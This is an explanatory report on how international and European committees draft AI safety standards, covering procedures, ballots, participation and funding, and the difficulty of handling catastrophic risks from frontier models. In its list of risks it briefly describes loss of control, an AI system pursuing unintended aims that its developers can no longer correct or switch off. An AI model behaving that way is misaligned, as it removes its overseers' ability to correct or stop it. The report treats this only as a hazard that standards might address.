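# Writing AI safety standards when participants disagree about catastrophic risk

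## Standards bodies, the documents they write and the risks in question

AI safety standards are technical documents that set out how to build, test and manage AI systems so that they do not cause harm. Committees of people from AI companies, consultancies, governments, universities and campaign groups write them. The committees settle the text by consensus, which means general agreement with no sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important group of stakeholders. A single member's objection does not prevent consensus. National standards bodies then vote on the draft.

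The method has a long record. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) puts ISO's output at more than 25,000 standards and related documents, on subjects from food safety to health care. With AI, though, committee members have to agree on the same text while disagreeing about whether one of the hazards is real. Some think the most capable models could contribute to mass death, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Others think this is improbable, impossible to measure, or a distraction from the harm AI does now.

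### The bodies and how they fit together

A standards body is an organisation that publishes technical standards under set rules. The table lists the ones that matter most for AI, along with NIST, a government agency that people often mistake for a standards body.

| Name | What it is | Part in AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | Worldwide federation of national standards bodies | Runs SC 42 together with IEC |
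| IEC | ISO's counterpart for electrical and electronic technology | Runs SC 42 together with ISO |
| SC 42 (in full ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) | Joint committee of ISO and IEC | Writes international AI standards |
| CEN and CENELEC | European counterparts of ISO and IEC | Run JTC 21 |
| JTC 21 | Joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | Writes European AI standards, including those for the EU AI Act |
| ETSI | European body for telecommunications | Writes standards on the security of AI |
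| ITU | United Nations agency for digital technologies | Writes standards for AI in telecom networks and some medical software |
| IEEE | International association of engineers | Writes its own standards, some on ethics in system design |
| ANSI | US member of ISO, which also accredits American standards developers | Provides SC 42's secretariat |
| INCITS | ANSI-accredited developer for information technology | Runs the US mirror committee for SC 42 |
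| NIST | Agency of the US Department of Commerce | Publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework |

Each country belongs to ISO through its national standards body, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany, and ISO has 170 of these members. ISO and IEC share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee for AI, SC 42, first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), by September 2025 SC 42 had 49 participating countries, 26 observing countries and more than 800 experts, about 250 of whom attend a typical plenary meeting. It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more.

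Most experts take part in SC 42 through a national mirror committee, the group inside a national standards body that decides the country's position and vote. Americans go through INCITS. The US also provides the secretariat, through ANSI, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as SC 42's chair until the end of 2027. Outside organisations can take part as liaisons, which see documents and contribute to the work but have no vote. Liaisons include ETSI, IEEE, ITU, the OECD, the European Commission and Consumers International.

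In Europe, CEN and CENELEC develop AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, which first met in June 2021. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) note in their guide to AI Act standards that the committee started early because it expected a formal request from the European Commission. CEN and CENELEC are independent of the Commission and can start projects without it, but they usually try to build on what ISO and IEC have already written. Two treaties between the organisations, the Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements, let them work on a shared text. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that SC 42 kept a group for cooperation with JTC 21 under the Vienna Agreement.

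SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI, and ISO and IEC published it in 2023. JTC 21 then took up the same text as a candidate European standard and sent it out for national comment in November 2025, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. If it passes, it also becomes a national standard under CEN-CENELEC's internal rules, which members must follow, as the cover page of another draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), states. A German expert could therefore argue over the same paragraph in DIN's mirror committee, in JTC 21 and in SC 42.

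NIST staff write a draft, invite public comment and decide the final text themselves, so no committee had to reach consensus on the AI Risk Management Framework. A company can still follow the framework much as it would follow a standard.

### Kinds of standard

AI standards serve very different purposes. Some define terms, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for AI. Other documents draw on it. For example, SC 42's specification on explaining machine-learning models uses its description of an AI system's life cycle.

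A management system standard covers how an organisation runs itself, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the main one for AI. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), standards of this type require an organisation to establish roles, processes for handling risk and a cycle of continuous improvement. They do not limit a model's capabilities. Risk guidance covers one part of this work in more detail. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations on how to find, assess and treat AI risks, but sets no requirements.

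A test method describes how to measure something. ISO/IEC 24029-2, for example, explains how to use formal methods (techniques of mathematical proof) to assess whether a neural network is robust, meaning roughly that its output stays stable when its input changes a little. Deciding which result is good enough requires a standard that sets a performance level, and AI has few of these. The closest example in ITU's report is ITU's own F.781.2, which specifies test protocols and evidence thresholds for medical software that uses AI.

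Pouget and colleagues explain the shortage by comparing AI with food. Experts can set a limit, in parts per million, on how much lead a lab may find in a representative sample of a food, and non-experts can then apply it. The experts can set this limit because they have long experience with both the food and lead. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the people writing the AI Act standards will arrive at similar numbers, because AI systems are too diverse and too new. They expect standards that describe a process and leave much to expert judgement.

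The drafting rules of ISO and IEC ask committees to specify performance wherever possible. ISO/IEC (2021) give the example of a table, which a standard should require to pass certain tests of stability and strength rather than to have four wooden legs. Most well-known AI standards instead prescribe what the company does, because nobody has agreed on what level of performance to require. The difference is large for catastrophic risk, because a standard with a test and a threshold could rule out a particular model, while a management standard can only make it more likely that somebody in the company notices the problem and has the authority to act.

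Documents also differ in status. Besides full International Standards, ISO and IEC publish Technical Specifications, for subjects that are still developing or where consensus is in doubt, and Technical Reports, which only convey information and cannot include recommendations. SC 42 uses all of these forms. For instance, its document on the benefits of AI systems is a Technical Report.

### Requirements, recommendations and certificates

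In a standard, the verb determines whether a clause is binding. A clause with "shall" is a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as "objectively verifiable criteria" from which an organisation may not deviate if it wants to claim conformity. A clause with "should" is a recommendation, a course of action that the committee thinks particularly suitable. An organisation can claim conformity without following any of the recommendations.

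The word "verifiable" in that definition limits what a standard can require. ISO/IEC tell committees to include only requirements that can be verified, and they ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. They also forbid committees to specify a product's reliability or lifespan if no known test can check the claim in a reasonably short time. These rules are sensible for cables but harder to satisfy for an event that has never happened.

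In certification, an outside firm audits an organisation against a standard's requirements and issues a certificate. For AI management systems, that standard is ISO/IEC 42001. Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out the competence auditors need, and accreditation bodies assess the auditors. These checks cover the management system, so a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 means that an auditor found the required processes in place, not that any given model is safe.

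Standards are voluntary in themselves, but contracts, courts and legislation can give companies strong reasons to follow them. A buyer can write a standard into a contract or require a certificate from suppliers, and then an audit decides who gets the business. A court can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Legislation is the strongest route, and the EU has a special mechanism for it. The Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that it asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a standard in support of a law, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a harmonised standard and carries a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and courts presume a company that follows it meets the legal duties it covers. A company may work from the text of the law instead, but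 it then has to defend its own reading.

The first AI standard to complete this route is EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as its effective date as a harmonised standard. The European Commission's request for the AI Act standards limits the presumption of conformity to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", so a subject that a committee leaves out has neither the presumption nor an agreed method.

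The EU relies heavily on these voluntary standards, as became clear when they ran late. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and its recitals cite the delay in preparing standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

### The risks in question

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or of comparably severe harm that is hard to reverse. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects. An event that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential, and a person can worry about such an event while thinking existential risk far-fetched. Committee members who talk about "extreme risks" without saying which kind they mean can easily misunderstand each other.

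Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term has no fixed technical boundary, and a model that counts as frontier this year will not count as frontier for long. People who worry about these models usually have one of the following in mind:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A model gives someone who lacks the training the instructions and troubleshooting that would otherwise take a specialist, and more people become able to kill on a large scale.
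- **Large cyberattacks.** A model finds and exploits weaknesses in software faster than defenders can repair them, and the targets include power grids, hospitals or water supplies.
- **Loss of control.** An AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off.

The weapons and cyber risks normally involve a person who wants to do harm. Loss of control can happen without one, and sceptics find it the hardest of these risks to believe. All of them depend on what a model can do, while ordinary AI standards mostly concern what an organisation uses a system for, such as sorting job applications or reading X-rays. The AI Act makes a similar division. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The standards that the Commission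 has requested from JTC 21 are for the high-risk systems.

SC 42's plan suggests that catastrophic risk is far from its daily work. Its working group on computational approaches lists a "potential AGI related topic" among things to consider in five years or more. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The entry is weak evidence because it is one line in one group's list of examples. ISO/IEC JTC 1 also reports new SC 42 projects on the risks of generative AI and on reporting AI incidents, either of which could turn out to be relevant. Still, nothing in the plan singles out catastrophic harm as a field of work.

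### One clause, several opinions

Suppose a working group is drafting a standard on testing general-purpose models, and one member proposes this clause: "Before release, the developer shall determine whether the model gives a person without specialist training substantial help in producing a biological weapon."

The member who proposed the clause works on biosecurity and thinks it is the most important in the document. A consultant who advises banks thinks the event will never happen and that her clients will pay for the paperwork. An engineer from a software company has no firm view on biological weapons, but he asks which test the developer is supposed to run and what score would count as "substantial".

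The engineer's question may well decide the matter. "Substantial help" is much like "sufficiently strong", and under the drafting rules the group cannot keep a requirement that nobody can verify. The consultant can therefore defeat the requirement without winning the argument over whether the harm is possible, by pointing out that the proposer has no agreed test and no past cases from which to derive a threshold. She may be acting in good faith, because a "shall" requirement with a poor test could lead to dangerous models being certified, which might be worse than having no test.

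The group can try to develop a better test, but it may lack the time and expertise. It can change "shall" to "should". Or it can drop the clause, which Pouget and colleagues describe as one way working groups deal with material that has proved very controversial. If the group softens or drops the clause, a developer who has never looked for the danger can truthfully claim to conform to the standard.

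## How a draft becomes a standard and who can block it

If the working group keeps its clause on biological weapons, it still has to get the clause through several rounds of comment and usually two ballots of national standards bodies. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in Part 1 of their Directives. ISO, IEC and JTC 1 each used to have a supplement with extra rules, but ISO (2026) told its committees in May that a single edition would replace them on 5 October 2026.

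### The ISO and IEC stages

The countries that work and vote in a committee are its participating members.

| Stage | Who decides | How long | What happens to an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members, by a two-thirds vote | 12-week ballot, sometimes 8 | A "no" counts only with a written justification |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group, by consensus | No fixed length | The experts discuss it until they reach consensus |
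| Committee draft | The chair, who judges whether the participating members have reached consensus | 8 to 16 weeks of comment on each draft | The committee has to respond to every comment |
| Enquiry ballot | All national bodies | 12 weeks | A "no" counts only with technical comments, and the committee has to try to resolve it |
| Final ballot | All national bodies | 6 weeks | A "no" counts only with technical comments, and it is too late to change the text |
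| Publication | The chief executive's office at ISO or IEC | Up to 6 weeks | The office corrects errors only |

The ballots and a single round of committee comments take 38 weeks in total, and most of the work happens between them. A project lapses automatically if it does not reach the enquiry ballot within 30 months or the final ballot within 36, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

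A national body or an outside organisation with the fullest kind of liaison can propose a standard. A non-profit with members in many countries could therefore submit a proposal on biological weapons to SC 42, though it could not vote on it. Sceptics can block the proposal with just over a third of the votes. They must give a reason, but the committee's secretariat is not allowed to judge the reason's merit.

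Besides winning the vote, a proposal needs at least five of the countries that approve it to nominate experts. This could be an obstacle for a subject that few countries know much about. If a committee can document that only a handful of countries have the knowledge, ISO and IEC let it ask for permission to go ahead with fewer than five.

The proposal also sets the scope, and widening it later takes another two-thirds vote. A member who wants a standard to cover catastrophic risk should therefore try to include it in the scope at the start, when the argument is over one sentence rather than a finished draft. A subject too immature for a full proposal can begin as a preliminary work item, which has no target dates but lapses after 24 months if nobody takes it further. The "potential AGI related topic" on SC 42's long-term list could start this way.

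### Consensus and sustained opposition

A committee draft goes to the enquiry ballot when the chair decides that the participating members have reached consensus. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on a substantial issue from any important group with a stake in the matter. The committee must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not need unanimity.

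An objection counts as sustained opposition only if the objectors raise it at a meeting where minutes are kept and stick to it. It must also be incompatible with what the rest of the committee agrees on. The objectors must make up an important part of one of the interests concerned, and the committee's leadership decides case by case what those interests are.

If the leadership thinks an objection does not amount to sustained opposition, it records the objection and carries on. If the objection does, the leadership has to try in good faith to resolve it, but it does not have to succeed. ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". Opponents can appeal, and a chair who is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised draft can rely on a two-thirds vote of the participating members.

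Under the rules, a minority gets a hearing, an attempt at compromise and an appeal. In practice it can probably get more, because the committee is short of time. Suppose the consultant from the earlier example persuades the insurers and software firms to join her in opposing the clause on biological weapons. Each new committee draft needs at least eight weeks for comment. If a meeting then fails to reach agreement, the secretariat has another 12 weeks to send out the next version. Any two participating members can also force a meeting if they disagree with the secretariat's plan to move the draft forward. The group could easily lose half a year over one clause, and it could end the dispute at once by deleting it.

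The expert who proposed the clause can oppose the deletion under the same rules. But a lone biosecurity expert is unlikely to count as an important part of the interests concerned, so the chair can record the objection and send the draft on without the clause. The rules therefore seem to favour whoever wants less text, at least when only a few members care about the text.

Sustained opposition has no role once the national bodies start voting. From then on, only the count matters.

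### How the votes add up

To pass either ballot, a draft needs approval from at least two thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Abstentions do not count, and neither do rejections without technical comments.

In a hypothetical ballot of 30 national members, all of them participating members, 19 approve, seven reject with technical comments and four abstain. Abstentions are not counted, which leaves 26 votes. Approval is 19/26, or 73%, which is above the required two thirds. But rejection is 7/26, or 27%, which is above the one-quarter limit, so the draft fails.

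Small changes would reverse the result:

- If one of the seven forgets to add technical comments, six rejections remain out of 25 votes. That is 24%, and the draft passes.
- If two of the four abstainers approve instead, there are seven rejections out of 28 votes. That is exactly a quarter, and the draft passes. Abstaining may look neutral, but here it helps the opponents.
- If two countries that only observe the committee vote in favour, the draft also passes, because their votes count towards the total.

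When only participating members vote, the quarter rule is the stricter of the two, so a draft needs the support of three quarters of them. If all 49 of SC 42's participating members voted and nobody else did, 13 could block a draft.

A country cannot make its approval conditional on changes to the draft. If it wants a clause removed, it must either approve and hope that the working group accepts its comment, or reject the whole document. Rejecting gives it more leverage, because the committee has to make every attempt to resolve negative votes. After the final ballot, any remaining comments wait for the next review, which for a first edition can be up to five years away, unless the committee decides to revise the standard sooner.

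If a draft fails the enquiry ballot, the committee can revise it and hold another eight-week ballot, return it to the committee stage, cancel the project or turn the draft into a Technical Specification. A Technical Specification may suit a divided committee because it needs approval from only two thirds of the participating members that vote, with no limit on rejections. The invented draft, with 73% approval, would pass. A Publicly Available Specification, which meets an urgent need and lasts six years at most, needs only a simple majority. Both kinds of document can contain requirements.

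A committee that is split over catastrophic risk could still publish a test for it as a specification, which has lower status than a full standard. The difference matters a lot in the EU, where only a full European Standard can become a harmonised standard. A company that followed a specification would therefore not get the presumption of conformity.

### The European stages

CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) set out a similar sequence with fewer ballots. The Technical Board, which oversees the two organisations' projects, decides whether to take up a project, and at least five members must commit to working on it. A "standstill" then begins. National standards bodies may not publish a new standard of their own that contradicts the European one or adds requirements within its scope, and this restriction continues after the European standard is published. If Denmark's national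 body thought a JTC 21 text was too weak on some hazard, it would have to ask the Technical Board for an exemption before issuing a stricter Danish version.

Experts in a working group write the draft, and the chair of JTC 21 judges whether there is consensus. If there is doubt, the committee can decide by a majority of its members, and it records any sustained opposition. The draft then goes to public enquiry for 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for more time beforehand. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, and the national bodies also vote.

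The working group then has to deal with the comments, which often conflict. Pouget and colleagues point out that the experts can flatly reject a country's comment, but the country may then vote "no" at the next stage. If the responses are very negative, the group may have to rewrite large parts of the text and hold a second enquiry, which is the last one allowed. The final step is an eight-week formal vote, in which members can only accept or reject the text. While any ballot is open, members may not formally discuss the document in official meetings or circulate positions on it through the official IT tools, so anyone who wants to change minds must do so earlier or in private.

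CEN and CENELEC count votes differently from ISO and IEC, and from each other. A CEN draft needs 55% of the votes, and the countries in favour must have 65% of the population of all voting countries. CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes and 71% of the votes after weighting by country. The 73% approval in the invented ballot meets the first condition in either system, so the outcome depends on which countries the seven opponents are. In CEN, they could block the draft if they included a few populous countries, but not if all seven were small.

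For work the Commission has requested, the organisations count votes twice, once for all members and once for a class of members the regulations call "Blue-type". Under CEN's *Voting policy*, a standard passes if the Blue-type members approve it, even if the full membership does not. If the full membership approves it but the Blue-type members do not, the committee discusses the matter and the Technical Board looks for a consensus. If the board finds none, its Blue-type members decide by weighted vote.

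The Commission has no vote, but it can hold up a draft before the ballots begin. At a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025, its representatives confirmed that they would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. The Commission had already reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements needed before it could become a harmonised standard. The drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. No minority of national bodies has this kind of influence over a working draft. However, the Commission checks only whether the text supports the law, so it will not add a hazard that the request does not cover.

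Experts are not allowed to reveal the contents of working drafts or the details of current discussions, so someone who notices that a published standard omits a hazard usually cannot find out who wanted it omitted. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has pressed the Commission on this point after an inquiry she opened in 2025.

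### The shortcuts of autumn 2025

JTC 21 missed the Commission's deadline of 30 April 2025, and by the start of October none of the requested standards had reached public enquiry. The Technical Board then intervened twice. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the European Trade Union Confederation provides the secretariat, covers both decisions.

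On 30 September the board stopped registering new work items not directly linked to the Commission's request. It acknowledged that some proposals met a market need, but it wanted the requested standards to get through public enquiry first. In practice, a working group had to finish dealing with the comments on its requested standards before it could start on anything new.

The board added a package of exceptional measures in mid-October. Under these measures, JTC 21 could publish a standard without a formal vote if the vote at public enquiry was positive. The board also asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive these texts for information and final comments.

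Under the ordinary rules, a committee may skip the formal vote only if it has accepted no technical changes since the enquiry. ETUC's account of the October package mentions no such condition. If there is none, a committee could rewrite a clause in response to comments and publish it without the national bodies voting on the new wording. That would remove the last chance for sceptics to block a clause on catastrophic risk, or for its supporters to protest if the committee had cut it.

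Some experts in JTC 21's working groups raised concerns about the board's decisions. ETUC does not spell these out, but they may have included that a small group settles the text and everyone else sees it late. The chair of JTC 21 responded with an implementation plan, drawn up with the leaders of the working groups and projects. ETUC says the plan takes the concerns into account.

The Commission sided with the board. According to the December issue of ETUC's newsletter, Commission representatives told the November meeting that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise. If they are right, the shortcuts can give only limited help, because skipping a formal vote saves eight weeks but the same overstretched experts still have to write the standard. A new calendar presented at the meeting sets strict time limits for resolving comments, which makes it harder to drag out a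 dispute but also leaves less time to settle one properly.

The pause on new work is probably the part that matters most for catastrophic risk. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, so a proposal for a standard on loss of control in general-purpose models, for example, would most likely have had to wait. Even within the requested work, the group writing the risk management standard had set aside earlier contributions towards a catalogue of risks to finish sooner, and planned to return to them as a separate project in 2026. ETUC does not list the risks in those contributions, so it is unclear whether any were catastrophic.

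### How long EN 18286 took

EN 18286, the quality management standard, shows roughly how fast the European route can be when the drafters agree. JTC 21 needed a new text because ISO/IEC 42001 did not cover everything the AI Act requires. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard was not fully aligned with the Act.

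The working group agreed on its draft unanimously on 14 October 2025. According to the Longterm Wiki, the public enquiry opened on 30 October and closed 12 weeks later, on 22 January 2026. National timetables varied. DIN (2026) published the German version for comment on 20 February, after the main enquiry had closed, and accepted comments until 20 April. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates the adoption to 12 July 2026. The text took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

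The standard took nine months to go from agreed draft to adoption, and another three to gain legal effect. About 24 weeks passed between the end of the enquiry and adoption, which is long enough for an eight-week formal vote. We therefore cannot tell from the dates alone whether JTC 21 used its new permission to skip that vote.

Writing the draft took longer than approving it. The Commission adopted its request in May 2023, and JTC 21 reported in September 2024 that all of its requested projects were being drafted, which suggests that the experts worked on this text for at least a year. The process took almost three years and five months from the request to legal effect. Adoption came more than 14 months after the original deadline.

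This was also a fairly easy case. The standard concerns how a company organises itself, and ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed from the beginning and welcomed the result in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The risk management standard has been much harder to settle. By December 2025 its working group had received more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft and was still reviewing the scope. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which gives the group until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

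A standard on catastrophic risk would probably have more in common with the risk management standard than with EN 18286. Even if it went as smoothly as EN 18286, a standard the Commission requested at the end of 2026 would not take effect until the spring of 2030. By then, the models its drafters had in mind when they started would no longer be at the frontier.

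## Who takes part and who pays

A standard that takes years to write needs experts who can keep working on it throughout, and somebody has to pay for their time. Organisations that worry about catastrophic risk tend to be small, so the cost of taking part partly determines whether anyone on the committee argues their case.

### Routes to a seat

Most JTC 21 experts join through their country's standards body. The European Commission, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), told the group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that any interested person or organisation can register with their national body and ask to take part. A newcomer typically joins the national mirror committee, and the national body can then appoint them to one of JTC 21's five working groups.

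EU law also recognises four European organisations that represent interests the national route might miss: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, Small Business Standards (SBS) and the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS). Other organisations can apply to become liaisons, as the children's rights group 5Rights has done. The European Commission sends its own officials, whom CEN and CENELEC call "European Counsellors".

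| Route | Who uses it in JTC 21 | Vote on drafts |
|---|---|---|
| National standards body | Companies, consultants, academics, public authorities, campaigners | Yes, but the country casts it |
| European stakeholder organisation | ANEC, ECOS, ETUC, SBS | No |
| Liaison organisation | 5Rights and others | No |
| European Counsellor | Commission officials | No |

Even an expert who takes the national route gets only a share in a vote. In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, slides he presented as chair of JTC 21, Hallensleben (2025) counts more than 1,000 experts at national level in about 25 countries, an average of about 40 per country. An expert who wants their country to support a clause on biological weapons has to persuade much of that group.

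An organisation without a vote can lobby the mirror committees one by one, but this is slow. The Commission reports that the four stakeholder organisations see fragmented participation at national level as a handicap. In June 2025, ETUC described ANEC's response, a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries. The members prepare to join their own countries' mirror committees and help draft comments for use at national level. A non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk could do the same if it found a willing person in each country.

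Some participants without a vote still have influence. SBS, a small-business organisation, provides the convenor who runs the meetings of Working Group 2. That group writes the quality management standard and the risk management standard, which is the document most likely to mention severe harm. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly observes. The Commission had seven officials registered when it replied to the Ombudsman, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act. They explain the law and point out where a draft falls short of it, but they do not write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed and commented on all the draft standards for the AI Act.

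### Fees, travel and hours

National bodies set their own membership terms, so any fee for a seat depends on the country. Travel costs are easier to estimate. JTC 21's plenary in Stavanger, Norway, lasted four days in May 2025 and was the committee's eleventh since June 2021, or about one every five months. National bodies take turns hosting. The February 2024 plenary was held in Microsoft's Dublin office and the next one at the university in Bath. CEO asked whether the Dublin venue created a conflict of interest, and the Commission answered that the host body chooses the venue.

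Members could join the Stavanger meeting online and save the fare, but they would probably miss the corridor conversations where people work out compromises. Anyone who also followed SC 42 had a plenary in Delhi the month before.

Working time is likely to cost more than travel. Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), a law firm's digest, puts the average time to develop a European standard at around six years. An expert who gave one day a week to a single standard, for 45 weeks a year, would spend 270 working days on it over those six years, which is more than a full year's salary.

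The European Commission gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC, and SBS has received €1.65 million. The money is for standards work on every subject, including AI. According to the Commission's evaluation of the system, it offsets most of what the four organisations spend on taking part.

A non-profit that works on catastrophic risk does not fit any of the four categories (small firms, consumers, the environment and social interests), but it can look for money elsewhere. StandICT.eu, an EU initiative, funds individual experts, and the Commission has offered grants for recruiting specialists from societal organisations, universities and small firms. These could pay for someone's time on a project, but they are less dependable than an operating grant.

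*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, includes interviews with JTC 21 experts about their standards work. Experts from large companies tend to work in teams because their employers can afford it. Academics and people from civil society are often frustrated because they struggle to find the time and money to take part.

Interviews of this kind can show how participants experience the committee, but not whose wording ended up in the drafts. Still, having a team would plausibly help. In May 2025 a single working group had projects on logging, language processing, data and bias, computer vision and a taxonomy of AI methods. A company can put a different person on each, while an academic with a day a week has to pick one and may miss something important in the others. The shortcuts of autumn 2025 may have widened the gap, since the Technical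 Board wanted small drafting groups of experts who were already active.

### How many people JTC 21 has

Published figures for the size of JTC 21 range from 143 to more than 300, partly because they count different things.

| Figure | Date | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | January 2025 | CEO | Participants CEO could identify |
| More than 200 | January 2025 | Commission | Registered experts |
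| Over 160 | May 2025 | ETUC | People at the Stavanger plenary, in the room or online |
| More than 300 | May 2025 | CADE | Experts "brought together" in Stavanger |
| About 200 | September 2025 | Hallensleben | Experts working directly in JTC 21 |

*European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*, a report by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, gives the figure that differs from the others. CADE and ETUC both present their figures as attendance, so they cannot both be right. ETUC's newsletter is the better source, because members of JTC 21 review it before publication. CADE also writes that the 300 came together "alongside over 1,000 specialists from national mirror committees", and those specialists were certainly not all in Stavanger. CADE may have reported the total from a membership list as attendance, and that list could have included observers and people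 who had stopped attending.

The best estimate is therefore that about 200 people work directly in JTC 21, and perhaps four in five of them came to Stavanger. The 1,000 or more people at national level are a separate group for most purposes, although some of the 200 also sit on a mirror committee.

### Whom the experts work for

CEO's count, published in January 2025, found that 54 of the 143 people came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55% (Euronews, 2025). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. Civil society made up 9%. CEO put academia at 16% in its questions to the Commission, which leaves about a fifth for everyone else.

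CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, so CEO had to identify people itself. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 experts at the time, CEO failed to identify 57 of them. The true share who worked for a company or a consultancy would then have been between 39%, if none of the 57 did, and 68%, if all of them did. CEO's count is good evidence that industry had a large presence but weaker evidence that it had a majority.

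JTC 21's own count gives the opposite result. In March 2025, its inclusiveness task group asked members in a questionnaire which interest they represented. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, it had told CEO that industry was still in the majority.

The two counts may conflict less than they appear to, because a freelance consultant could well tick "independent" on a questionnaire, whereas CEO grouped consultancies with companies. Taking the 24 consultants out of CEO's industry total lowers the company share from a majority to 38%. CEN and CENELEC keep the survey results on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many members replied or what "independent" meant.

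Some people may also not fit a single label. Hallensleben's title slide lists five roles, including chair of JTC 21, chief trust officer of the company Resaro and co-chair of an OECD group on AI risk. Anyone who counts him only once has to choose which role to count him under.

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for the national mirror committees, which decide how each country votes. A multinational with offices in ten countries can try to place someone on ten of these committees, while a non-profit with one office can normally manage only one. If large companies do place people on several committees, counts of JTC 21 alone understate their influence.

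The Commission defends a strong industry presence by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to interpret what the AI Act requires on fundamental rights. A similar doubt applies to catastrophic risk. Engineers who build hiring software know a lot about AI systems but usually have no reason to know what stops an amateur from growing a pathogen.

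The industry share is only a rough guide to how a committee would treat our clause on biological weapons, because these counts don't measure what anyone believes about catastrophic risk. Google and Microsoft develop advanced models, so their experts may have colleagues who test for dangerous capabilities. A campaigner for workers' rights may think catastrophic risk is a distraction.

### The inclusiveness task group

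SBS and ETUC started the inclusiveness task group in January 2023 to involve a wider range of people in the work. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the start, and ANEC later supplied a co-chair. The group meets monthly, and its active members include the Commission and a few industry representatives. Besides the questionnaire, it helps produce a newsletter that ETUC distributes. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman.

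The task group has also heard from people who have no seat. In April 2025 it held an online workshop with the AI Standards Hub for invited civil society groups from several countries. The project editors of the risk management standard presented its structure, and the guests gave their views. An organisation worried about loss of control could raise the subject at such a workshop, which would take only an afternoon. It would then depend on a working group member to turn the point into a comment and defend it.

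### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

On 16 July 2025, CEO took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The complaint (2025/1974/MIK) was against the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, which the Ombudsman cannot investigate.

CEO relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them. CEO argued that the people who write such texts should work in the open and that the Commission, which oversees the process, has a duty to make sure they do. It wanted the Commission to:

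- publish the affiliations of the experts
- have consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- open the minutes and working documents of committees and working groups
- improve the balance of interests

CEO's model was the set of rules the Commission applies to its own expert groups.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025, and the Commission sent a detailed reply in February 2026. On affiliations, it said the internal platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. It also cited CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, which restricts participants from revealing who said what, or who they work for, without consent.

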